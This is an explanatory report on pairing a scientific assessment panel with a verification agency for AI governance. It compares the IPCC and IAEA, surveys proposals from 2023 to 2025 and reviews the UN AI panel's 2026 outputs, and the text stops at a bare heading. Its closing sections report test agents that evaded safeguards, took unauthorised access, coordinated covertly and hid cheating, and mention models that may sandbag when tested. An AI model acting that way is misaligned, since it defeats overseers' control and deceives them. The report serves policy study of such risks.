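# Pairing a scientific assessment panel with a verification agency for AI

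## The climate panel, the nuclear agency and what each lacks for AI

Some proposals for the international governance of advanced AI would create two bodies together. An assessment panel of experts, usually modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would review the evidence and report what is known without making rules. A standing verification agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set or apply standards and check whether states or companies meet them. Both would deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

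Governments have two separate problems with AI models. They and their expert advisers disagree about what the models can do and how dangerous they may become. And if governments did agree on a rule, none of them could tell whether a developer in another country was following it. A scientific panel would work on the first problem and a verification agency on the second. A "paired design" gives these jobs to two linked bodies, or to two organs under one treaty. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but no international agency inspects AI developers.

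### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member governments, but scientists write its reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that covers environmental negotiations, describes hundreds of volunteers who read thousands of published papers and summarise what is known about the causes of climate change, its effects and the ways to limit them. They do no new research and collect no climate data. Three working groups each write a volume of the assessment, and a shorter synthesis report combines them.

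An IPCC volume starts with a meeting that drafts an outline, which the member governments must approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected officers of the working group choose among them. Under the panel's rules of procedure, as last amended (IPCC 2013), the text then goes through three rounds of review. Experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments comment on a second, and governments comment again on the summary. Authors are supposed to describe rival views that have real scientific support, and to use a standard vocabulary to state how certain each finding is.

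The IPCC lists 234 authors from 64 countries for the first volume of its sixth assessment, which covers the physical science and draws on more than 14,000 publications. People sometimes quote these figures for the whole assessment, which is larger. By the IPCC's count, 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments took part in the review, and the successive drafts received about 78,000 comments.

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a room with the scientists who drafted it. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), the scientists are there to make sure that any change to the summary still agrees with the underlying chapters. So a government can argue about emphasis and wording, and can hold up a sentence for hours, but under the rules it cannot add a finding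 that the chapters do not support.

Approval is laborious. The rules set aside five to seven working days for governments to go through a synthesis report with a summary of five to ten pages. When delegates met in March 2023 to approve the latest one, much of the draft was copied word for word from reports that governments had already endorsed. They still went through it line by line, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) recorded a session that lasted until two in the morning. De Pryck argues in *Governmental Approval* that this process makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the text. Having negotiated the wording, they will find it awkward to dismiss later.

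The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can report how much warming goes with a given path of emissions, but it leaves the choice of path to governments. The one partial exception is that an IPCC task force does prescribe how to measure something, in its practical guidelines for compiling national inventories of greenhouse gases.

A full IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which adds that this allows time for the extensive review that makes the reports hard to fault. The IPCC's timeline for the physical science volume begins with an outline meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017. Reviewers received the first draft in April 2019 and the second in March 2020, and the authors stopped admitting new literature at the end of January 2021.

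### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was established in 1957, a year after its founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature. The Statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that no one uses its help for military purposes. The agency has three main organs. The General Conference, made up of all member states, meets every year and approves the budget. The Board of Governors, with 35 states, makes most of the decisions that affect inspections. The outgoing Board fills some seats with the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the rest. Each governor has one vote, a simple majority settles most questions, and no state has a veto. The third organ is the secretariat, led by a Director General, whose staff, including inspectors, may not take instructions from any government.

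The agency also writes safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property. It applies them to its own operations and to projects it assists, but to a country's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. The power to write a standard therefore does not by itself give the agency the power to inspect for compliance.

The agency inspects mainly as part of another function, safeguards, which uses declarations, measurements and visits to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Each state signs an agreement with the agency and declares what nuclear material it holds, where, and in what kind of facility. The agency compares these declarations with everything else it knows about the country, designs an approach for that state and plans the year's inspections.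 The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes this cycle in four stages.

The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares inspecting a plant to auditing a bank. Inspectors check the plant's records against what the state reported to the agency, then check that the material is there. They count and weigh items, take radiation readings and send small samples to the agency's laboratories. They also compare the building with the design the state submitted. They may collect environmental samples, in which traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended systems keep a record. The IAEA (2025) reported over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities.

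The agency's inspections depend on a unit of measurement called the "significant quantity", which the IAEA (2015) defines as roughly the amount of material with which making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. An inspector who finds uranium missing can therefore say how much the loss matters.

Once a year the IAEA's secretariat draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to the Board. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that how much it can conclude depends on how much the state has agreed to show. The agency can conclude nothing about a state with no agreement. If a state has signed only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude at most that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. Some states have also added an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, and the agency may then be able to conclude that all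 nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use. By the IAEA's figures, 137 states had both agreements in force in 2024, and 75 of them received this broader conclusion.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. When the Board finds that a state has not complied, the Statute requires it to report the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, and to call on the state to remedy the breach. The Board may also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for material back. Such findings are rare, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to then.

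The latest referral, of Iran, came 15 months after the Board found the country in non-compliance. The Board made that finding on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The UK government (2025) told the Board that the resolution left open when to report Iran to the Security Council. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, the United States followed, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The Board then put off the report three more times, according to an opinion article, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to refer Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which can both veto Security Council action, voted against. When the Board referred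 Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Action is unlikely this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Eight weaknesses

Neither the climate panel nor the nuclear agency would suit AI without changes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a survey of possible institutions by researchers from AI companies and universities, contains much of the case against each model. An assessment panel on its own would have four weaknesses for AI.

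1. It has no power to act. An IPCC report binds nobody. An AI panel on the same pattern could report that a certain kind of model helps people to make biological weapons, and a developer could lawfully release one the following week unless some other body had a rule against it.

2. Its authors see mostly published evidence. The IPCC's rules do let them use unpublished material, but they must justify it and reviewers must be able to get hold of it. Test results that a developer keeps confidential would normally fail that condition. The published record may also be thin: Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and set it against the 14,000 papers behind the climate report.

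3. It is slow. Ho and colleagues remark that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A panel with a six-year cycle would be describing systems that few people still used. The UN's panel is to report every year, which leaves less time for review.

4. Governments can politicise it. Approval of IPCC summaries has become harder as climate change has become more contentious, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ho and colleagues expect AI to be more exposed than climate, because states would nominate the experts and there is no equally robust scientific discipline to stand between those experts and political interests.

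A verification agency alone would have a different set.

5. It has no agreed account of the risk. IAEA inspectors do not have to persuade anyone that enough plutonium makes a bomb. AI experts disagree even about whether advanced systems could threaten human survival. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* mentions a database at MIT that has grown to 1,600 AI risks, while the EU sorts risks by severity and the US standards institute by who or what suffers the harm. An agency would have to choose which of these to inspect for, and would have little authority for the choice.

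6. It has no agreed thing to measure. There is no "significant quantity" of dangerous capability, and this is one of several objections to the nuclear comparison. Ho and colleagues point out that training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, which inspectors might be able to track. That would tell them that somebody was training a large model. It would tell them much less about what the model could do.

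7. Its standards age quickly. International standard-setting is usually slow, and the more states take part the slower it tends to be. By the time members have agreed on a test, developers may be building models for which it is the wrong test.

8. It has no assured consent. Safeguards reach only states that have signed an agreement, and even a signature does not guarantee entry. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the IAEA (2026) Director General said that the agency could not carry out its safeguards duties in Iran except at the Bushehr power plant. For AI, Ho and colleagues add the worry that inspectors could expose state secrets to a rival, and they recall that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed.

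The argument for pairing a panel with an agency is that each supplies what the other lacks. The agency could turn the panel's findings into duties, check that developers met them, and inspect evidence that companies do not publish. The panel could give the agency a government-endorsed account of the risk, advise it on what to measure, and warn it when a standard was out of date. The panel might also help secure states' consent. Ho and colleagues suggest that broad agreement about the risks could draw states into a monitoring scheme, and the Global Observatory article calls technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms. It is less clear how an agency would make a panel faster or keep governments from fighting over the panel's summaries.

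## Proposals that join the two, and how they divide the work

Most plans that include both a panel and an agency also include other bodies, such as a research laboratory, a crisis board or a political council. Most spend only a sentence or two on how the panel and the agency would work together. The plans are easiest to compare by who would do each of five jobs: assessing the evidence, setting standards, monitoring compliance, raising the alarm when something dangerous appears, and enforcing the rules.

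### Eight functions and four institutions

Ho and colleagues first list eight functions that an international body might perform for AI, and then imagine institutions to carry them out. Four of the functions concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier models, and giving people access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves.

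Ho and colleagues assign consensus-building to a Commission on Frontier AI, their assessment panel. Because there was little research for it to review, they would let it do more than the IPCC does. It could hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a "conceptual framework" that gives different fields a common language, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity did. They are not sure the Commission would work. If a broadly representative Commission could not agree, or could not agree quickly enough, they think smaller, less official advisory panels might work better.

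Ho and colleagues give all four functions that concern rules to an Advanced AI Governance Organization. They say it should set standards and help governments apply them, but only that it might monitor compliance. They describe several kinds of monitoring, some much more intrusive than others. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could check that governments adopt and enforce the international rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Robert Trager, one of the paper's authors, and others have developed this approach for AI as "jurisdictional certification". Or inspectors could look for large data centres and enter them, which comes closest to IAEA safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive methods to be harder to agree on. Inspection is therefore one option, and the organisation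 might spend most of its time writing standards.

The other two proposed institutions are a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project. The Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it. The Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers a lot of computing power and access to companies' models.

Ho and colleagues briefly consider combining these institutions and call the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing". The Commission could do its own research, or the Project could start to summarise the field and gradually take over the Commission's role. They do not suggest joining the Commission to the Governance Organization. A laboratory would help with one of the panel's weaknesses, since researchers with access to models could produce evidence missing from the published literature. But that access depends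 on agreements with developers, who may fear that outsiders will copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Ho and colleagues think researchers could design many safety tests with only the sort of access a customer has. Research into how a model works inside needs the weights, though an older model would often be enough. Even if the panel had a laboratory, developers would still be free to ignore its findings.

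In the paper, Ho and colleagues link the Commission to the Governance Organization only indirectly, hoping that agreement about the risks would make states more willing to adopt standards. They also say that a standard-setter may need to work with faster-moving expert bodies, but they do not say that the Commission would be one of these, and they have reason to doubt it. Nothing in their scheme requires the Governance Organization to respond to the Commission's findings.

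The eight functions that Ho and colleagues list omit two of the five jobs: raising an alarm between reports and imposing penalties. Although they call their second group of functions "rulemaking and enforcement", they leave penalties to states, which might refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as they refuse flights from places without ICAO certification.

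### A board for emergencies

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), published the same summer, does make someone responsible for the alarm. It proposed at least three separate arrangements. Ian Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running another AI company, so he was writing about rules for his own industry.

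The first arrangement is a scientific body like the IPCC. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page summary, calls it the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposes that the UN convene it. The panel would assess risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical remedies.

The second regime is for the United States and China, and borrows from arms control. A third party would propose limits, police them, and monitor hardware such as advanced chips and data centres. In the Eurasia Group version, the largest technology companies of both countries would help establish the regime. Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to sign any agreement on AI, although governments would keep a veto.

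The third is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the financial system. The new board would look for weak points, coordinate responses to crises and deal with companies directly.

Bremmer and Suleyman need the third body, the board, because of their own objection to the nuclear comparison. A government may be able to control the chips that developers need to train the most capable models. Once trained, though, a model runs on far fewer chips, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Their example is Llama-1, a large Meta model that leaked onto the internet within days of its release in March 2023. Inspectors in data centres would not have helped against that leak. The board would deal with models already in circulation. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board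 would have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so.

No other plan from 2023 gives an international body such direct power over a model already in circulation, but the board would probably struggle to use that power. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves write that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading. A board that relied on those governments could presumably delay a dangerous model's spread and warn people about it, but could seldom get it back.

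### A panel now, and perhaps an agency later

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. According to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*, he had already told reporters that he would react favourably to a new UN agency for AI and had suggested the IAEA as a model. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), recommended a scientific panel but not an agency.

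The panel would publish a yearly survey of what AI can do and what risks it brings, along with quarterly digests on AI and development. It would issue extra reports on emerging issues, especially new risks and serious gaps in the rules. The General Assembly created a panel the following year.

The advisers gave lighter bodies some of the work that an agency might have done. One was a policy dialogue, in which governments and others would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate", and voluntarily share information about incidents too big for their own authorities to handle. Another was an AI standards exchange. The main international standards organisations had adopted three AI standards by the end of 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness". The exchange would keep a register of standards,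 debate their quality and point out where new ones were needed, but it would not write any itself. Members of the scientific panel would take part alongside the people who write standards.

The advisers consulted widely and received more than 250 written submissions. They concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. These are mainly judgements about what governments would accept in 2024. The report gives arguments both for and against the need for an agency. One argument against is that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material, whereas none of this is true of dangerous uses of AI. In favour of an agency, the advisers warned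 that AI develops so fast that waiting for a threat to emerge may leave too little time to respond.

So the group left the question open. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a member of the group, told journalists that the report did not rule out an agency. It suggests three developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems in use that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". A single agency could then do nearly all the work in the other plans: promote safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

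The advisers also thought that the scientific panel could commission research on when the world would need such an agency. The panel would therefore come first and help governments decide whether to create the agency. But none of the three developments has a defined measure, and nobody is responsible for announcing that one has happened. A government that did not want an agency could argue for years about whether a particular system was uncontrollable.

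### Treaty drafts

A treaty can put scientific advice and inspection under one agreement from the start. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* balances the two most evenly. A framework convention is a treaty that states general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The proposed protocol would sort AI systems into tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would need no coordinated rules, and riskier ones would need a licence under common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and states would prohibit any that posed an extreme risk to humanity until safety measures were good enough.

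Five bodies could run the scheme: a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor how states apply them, the laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The commission and the agency are much like the first two institutions that Ho and colleagues describe. The council is the important addition because the choice of tier for a new kind of system is partly scientific and partly political, and the council can make that choice with the scientists' advice.

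Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with no separate panel in its governing structure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards human extinction as a likely result of building AI much smarter than people with current methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification.

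The proposed treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer can use to train a model. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would need approval and the authorities would monitor the work. Below that there would be no restriction. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training a new model on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

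Scher and colleagues would also limit some AI research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without more computation. Readers had raised this problem when the campaign group ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing superintelligence. One thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres would not easily stop algorithms from improving. A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs. To check it, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

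They omit safety standards for superintelligence because, in their view, nobody, including any international standards body, knows how to give such a system human values, so a standard would have nothing to require yet. The treaty instead relies on a prohibition, which mostly needs verification but would still need scientific judgement in two places.

Scher and colleagues set low thresholds for training computation because, they admit, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also note that a given amount of computation produces a more capable model as methods improve, so someone would have to keep checking whether the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold was still low enough.

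The other is the end of the halt. The treaty is supposed to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement calling for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this is possible. Under their structure, the Executive Council would presumably decide when that condition had been met. Without an independent panel, a US–China council would struggle to persuade anyone else that its decision was scientific.

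A related draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for the same conclusion about extinction. Article III of the draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency made up of a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The conference would set policy and the budget, and would revise the treaty's annexes when the Council recommended it. Under Article IX, the agency would place auditors inside some high-risk organisations, such as ones that used to do AI research, and reports based on what they learned would go to the Council. The people who make the rules would thus get valuable information about compliance inside laboratories, but an auditor is not necessarily the right person to say whether a rule still makes sense.

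ControlAI's plan begins with national laws meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. A second phase adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

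Like the two superintelligence drafts, these plans assume an answer to the question that an assessment panel would study. This saves time with people who accept the premise but does nothing to persuade a government that doesn't. When ControlAI announced its plan, an anonymous reader quickly checked the factual claims in its introduction and judged about half of them accurate, though another reader disputed the method. That check is weak evidence of the plan's merits, but diplomats from a sceptical government would probably examine the plan in much the same way. They would find it harder to dispute an assessment that their own government had endorsed.

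*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals since 2023 and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Under this treaty, national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could have development paused if they judged the risk unacceptable.

### Panel only, agency only

Three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. It proposed an international authority, something like the IAEA, over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The proposal did not include a scientific panel, so it left open who would decide what level of capability was dangerous.

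In October, Suleyman and Bremmer joined five others, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, to propose an International Panel on AI Safety. Modeled on the IPCC, it would give governments regular, independent assessments of AI and its risks, but would have no power over developers. Two months earlier, Bremmer and Suleyman had called for the panel, the monitoring regime and the crisis board together. The panel was probably the easiest of the three to set up, because no state or company would have to admit inspectors.

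The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, thought the search for a single institution had faded by the following spring. It argued that AI posed too many kinds of problem and involved too many different actors for one body, so many people now expected several overlapping ones.

### Who would do what

"No owner" in the table means that the plan gives the job to no international body.

| Proposal | Assessing evidence | Setting standards | Monitoring compliance | Raising alarms | Enforcing |
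|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Governance Organization | Governance Organization, perhaps | No owner | No owner; states could bar imports |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | UN-convened panel | Third party for US–China limits; existing standards bodies | US–China regime, policed by a third party | Geotechnology Stability Board | The same board, or national authorities at its direction |
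| United Nations advisers | Scientific panel | Existing standards bodies, meeting in an exchange | No owner for now | Panel's extra reports; voluntary reports by states | No owner for now |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Scientific commission | Agency | Agency | No owner | Council decides; a separate mechanism settles disputes |
| Scher and colleagues | No separate body | Limits in the treaty, which can change | Technical body, plus US and Chinese checks | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | States, through sanctions and, if needed, disruption |
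| If Anyone Builds It | No separate body | Conference, on the council's advice | Agency, with embedded auditors | Auditors' reports to the council | Conference considers cases |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | National AI institutes | Treaty | National AI institutes | National AI institutes | The institutes could have development paused |
| International Panel on AI Safety | Panel | No owner | No owner | Panel, through its reports | No owner |
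| *Governance of superintelligence* | No owner | International authority | International authority | No owner | International authority |

Only the proposals in the first two rows of the table and the *Framework Convention* have both a separate scientific body and someone to monitor compliance, and Ho and colleagues are unsure about the monitoring. The drafts with the most intrusive inspection have no panel, while the UN plan has the best-developed panel but no inspectors. This is probably because people already convinced that AI may kill everyone want inspectors quickly, while the UN group had to satisfy member states and recommended what they would tolerate.

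The plans agree more about what inspectors could look at. Scher and colleagues and Bremmer and Suleyman focus on chips and data centres, as do Ho and colleagues when they discuss intrusive monitoring, because these are large and expensive and come from few suppliers. The plans also agree that a scientific panel should advise rather than make rules. The "conditional" treaty is an exception, because the institutes that judge the risk could also trigger the pause.

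Raising alarms is the job most often left to neither body. A panel reports on a schedule, and inspectors look for breaches of existing rules. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that no standard mentions, the developer has broken no rule, so the inspectors have nothing to report, and the panel may not describe the problem until its next assessment. Bremmer and Suleyman's board and the UN panel's extra reports are both attempts to fill this gap. The UN panel would depend on researchers or companies to tell it what they had found. The board would deal with companies directly, but it has no stated right to enter their laboratories.

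The plans are vaguest about how the panel and the agency would work together. Bremmer and Suleyman expect the scientific body's reports to "inform" negotiations, as the IPCC's reports inform the climate talks, and the UN advisers make the same comparison for their panel and policy dialogue. The comparison overstates the dialogue's power, because the dialogue would share good practice and could not adopt binding commitments as a climate conference can. It also covers only negotiators, who read a report and then bargain. An inspector needs something more exact, such as a test to run or a number to compare with a limit, and none of the plans that have both bodies explains who would develop these from the panel's findings.

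## The assessment panel: how evidence on AI becomes an agreed finding

Since July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel) has published findings that an agency could build rules on, in a preliminary report on AI in general and a shorter brief about one incident. The panel's 40 members agreed on the contents among themselves. No government had to approve either text, which is the biggest difference from the IPCC. Specialists in international institutions disagree about whether leaving out government approval was a good idea.

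### Forty members and few rules

A four-page UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the Panel's mandate. Members assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by synthesising existing research. Like the IPCC's authors, they run no experiments. They must give the UN one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and they may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their remit excludes military AI.

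Candidates for the panel applied through an open call, and the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that there were more than 2,600. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's own technology office reviewed them. The Secretary-General had to consider governments' nominations but could also consider other candidates. He recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which voted to appoint them in February 2026. The United States complained that the process was not transparent. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist.

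The first members serve until 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so, but disclosure does not exclude anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, although governments broadly agreed during the negotiations that the Panel should be independent of such firms. People who work at these firms know things about advanced models that outsiders don't, but they are also assessing their employers' products.

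The resolution gives very little detail on how the Panel should work. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides how authors prepare reports and who approves them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text that doesn't assign anyone to write the rules. The Panel's members had full discretion over the content of the preliminary report.

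Governments keep some indirect influence over the Panel. Its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Panel also depends on voluntary donations, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported its first report. The General Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end.

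Governments wanted to limit the UN's own influence too. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The technology office, under Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat anyway. Staff from the other agencies act as rapporteurs, and the three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

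### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. By then, members had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report lists 386 references, far fewer than an IPCC volume (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They include journal articles, papers not yet peer reviewed, statistics from the research group Epoch AI, and documents from AI companies.

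One example in the Panel's report is AI models that find security flaws in software. A model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In April 2026 the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a normal month of 2025. The Panel cites Anthropic, which developed the Mythos model, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and both were describing their own work. Outsiders can check a bug fix in Firefox fairly easily, but most claims about what an unreleased model can do are much harder to check, and the Panel's job does not include repeating the tests.

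The findings cover seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance

The most important finding for a verification agency is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. If the answers to a public test end up in the training data, a model may have memorized them. Models now get nearly perfect marks on a growing number of tests, so those tests no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and might do worse on purpose. An inspector would face all of these problems.

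The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they regulate but may be too late by the time they have it.

The members list seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is biological weapons, where studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but nobody understands well how large the risk is. Another is jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but little evidence about which of them work. So it can tell a future agency that current tests are inadequate, but it can't yet recommend a set of rules with a good record.

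A few errors suggest that the members had to work quickly. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The body of the report puts the figure at roughly 60%, counts from 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". None of these errors changes a conclusion, but three rounds of IPCC review would probably have caught them.

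The members sometimes come close to giving advice as well. They write that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own with tools such as a web browser, are a change that "demands action". They call for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. They describe a UN platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government that dislikes the UN might point out that the UN set up the Panel.

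The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, a yearly event of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The Dialogue's co-chairs then write a summary. The Panel must produce its first full annual report before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that Dialogue must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This is the closest the process comes to governments endorsing a text, but because they would be endorsing a list of priorities, it would remain unclear whether they accepted the Panel's account of the risks.

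### The brief on loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel published a brief about the break-in on 21 September. In July it had been planning briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, and the resolution let it change its plans without anyone's approval.

The brief combines an account of the incident with existing research on whether people can control AI agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarises the account, in which the agents got around the test's safeguards and gained unauthorised internet and administrator access. They coordinated across separate runs through an internal software tool that was not meant for communication, and concealed their attempts to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged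 more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published the same figures in August, so the Panel probably relied on other people's investigations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two readings of what went wrong. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards have not kept up with what models can do. The more serious possibility is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better isolation of test systems would address much of the first problem, and an inspector could check for it. The second would require developers to change how they train models, and there is no agreed test of whether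 a new method has worked.

Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He is right that the agents entered a real company's systems, but they were taking part in a test, so it is less clear how often agents in ordinary commercial use would behave this way.

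The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict that a severe case will happen, but it does not take the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards would work against agents that understood them and could plan around them. These conclusions are careful, but the press release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong claim to base on one incident, even with supporting laboratory research.

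The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version". The Council on Foreign Relations had noted in June that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That seems acceptable, because it meant the Panel had something to give world leaders when they met in New York that week. Guterres backed the brief the day it came out and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also noted a call for governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

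### The International AI Safety Report

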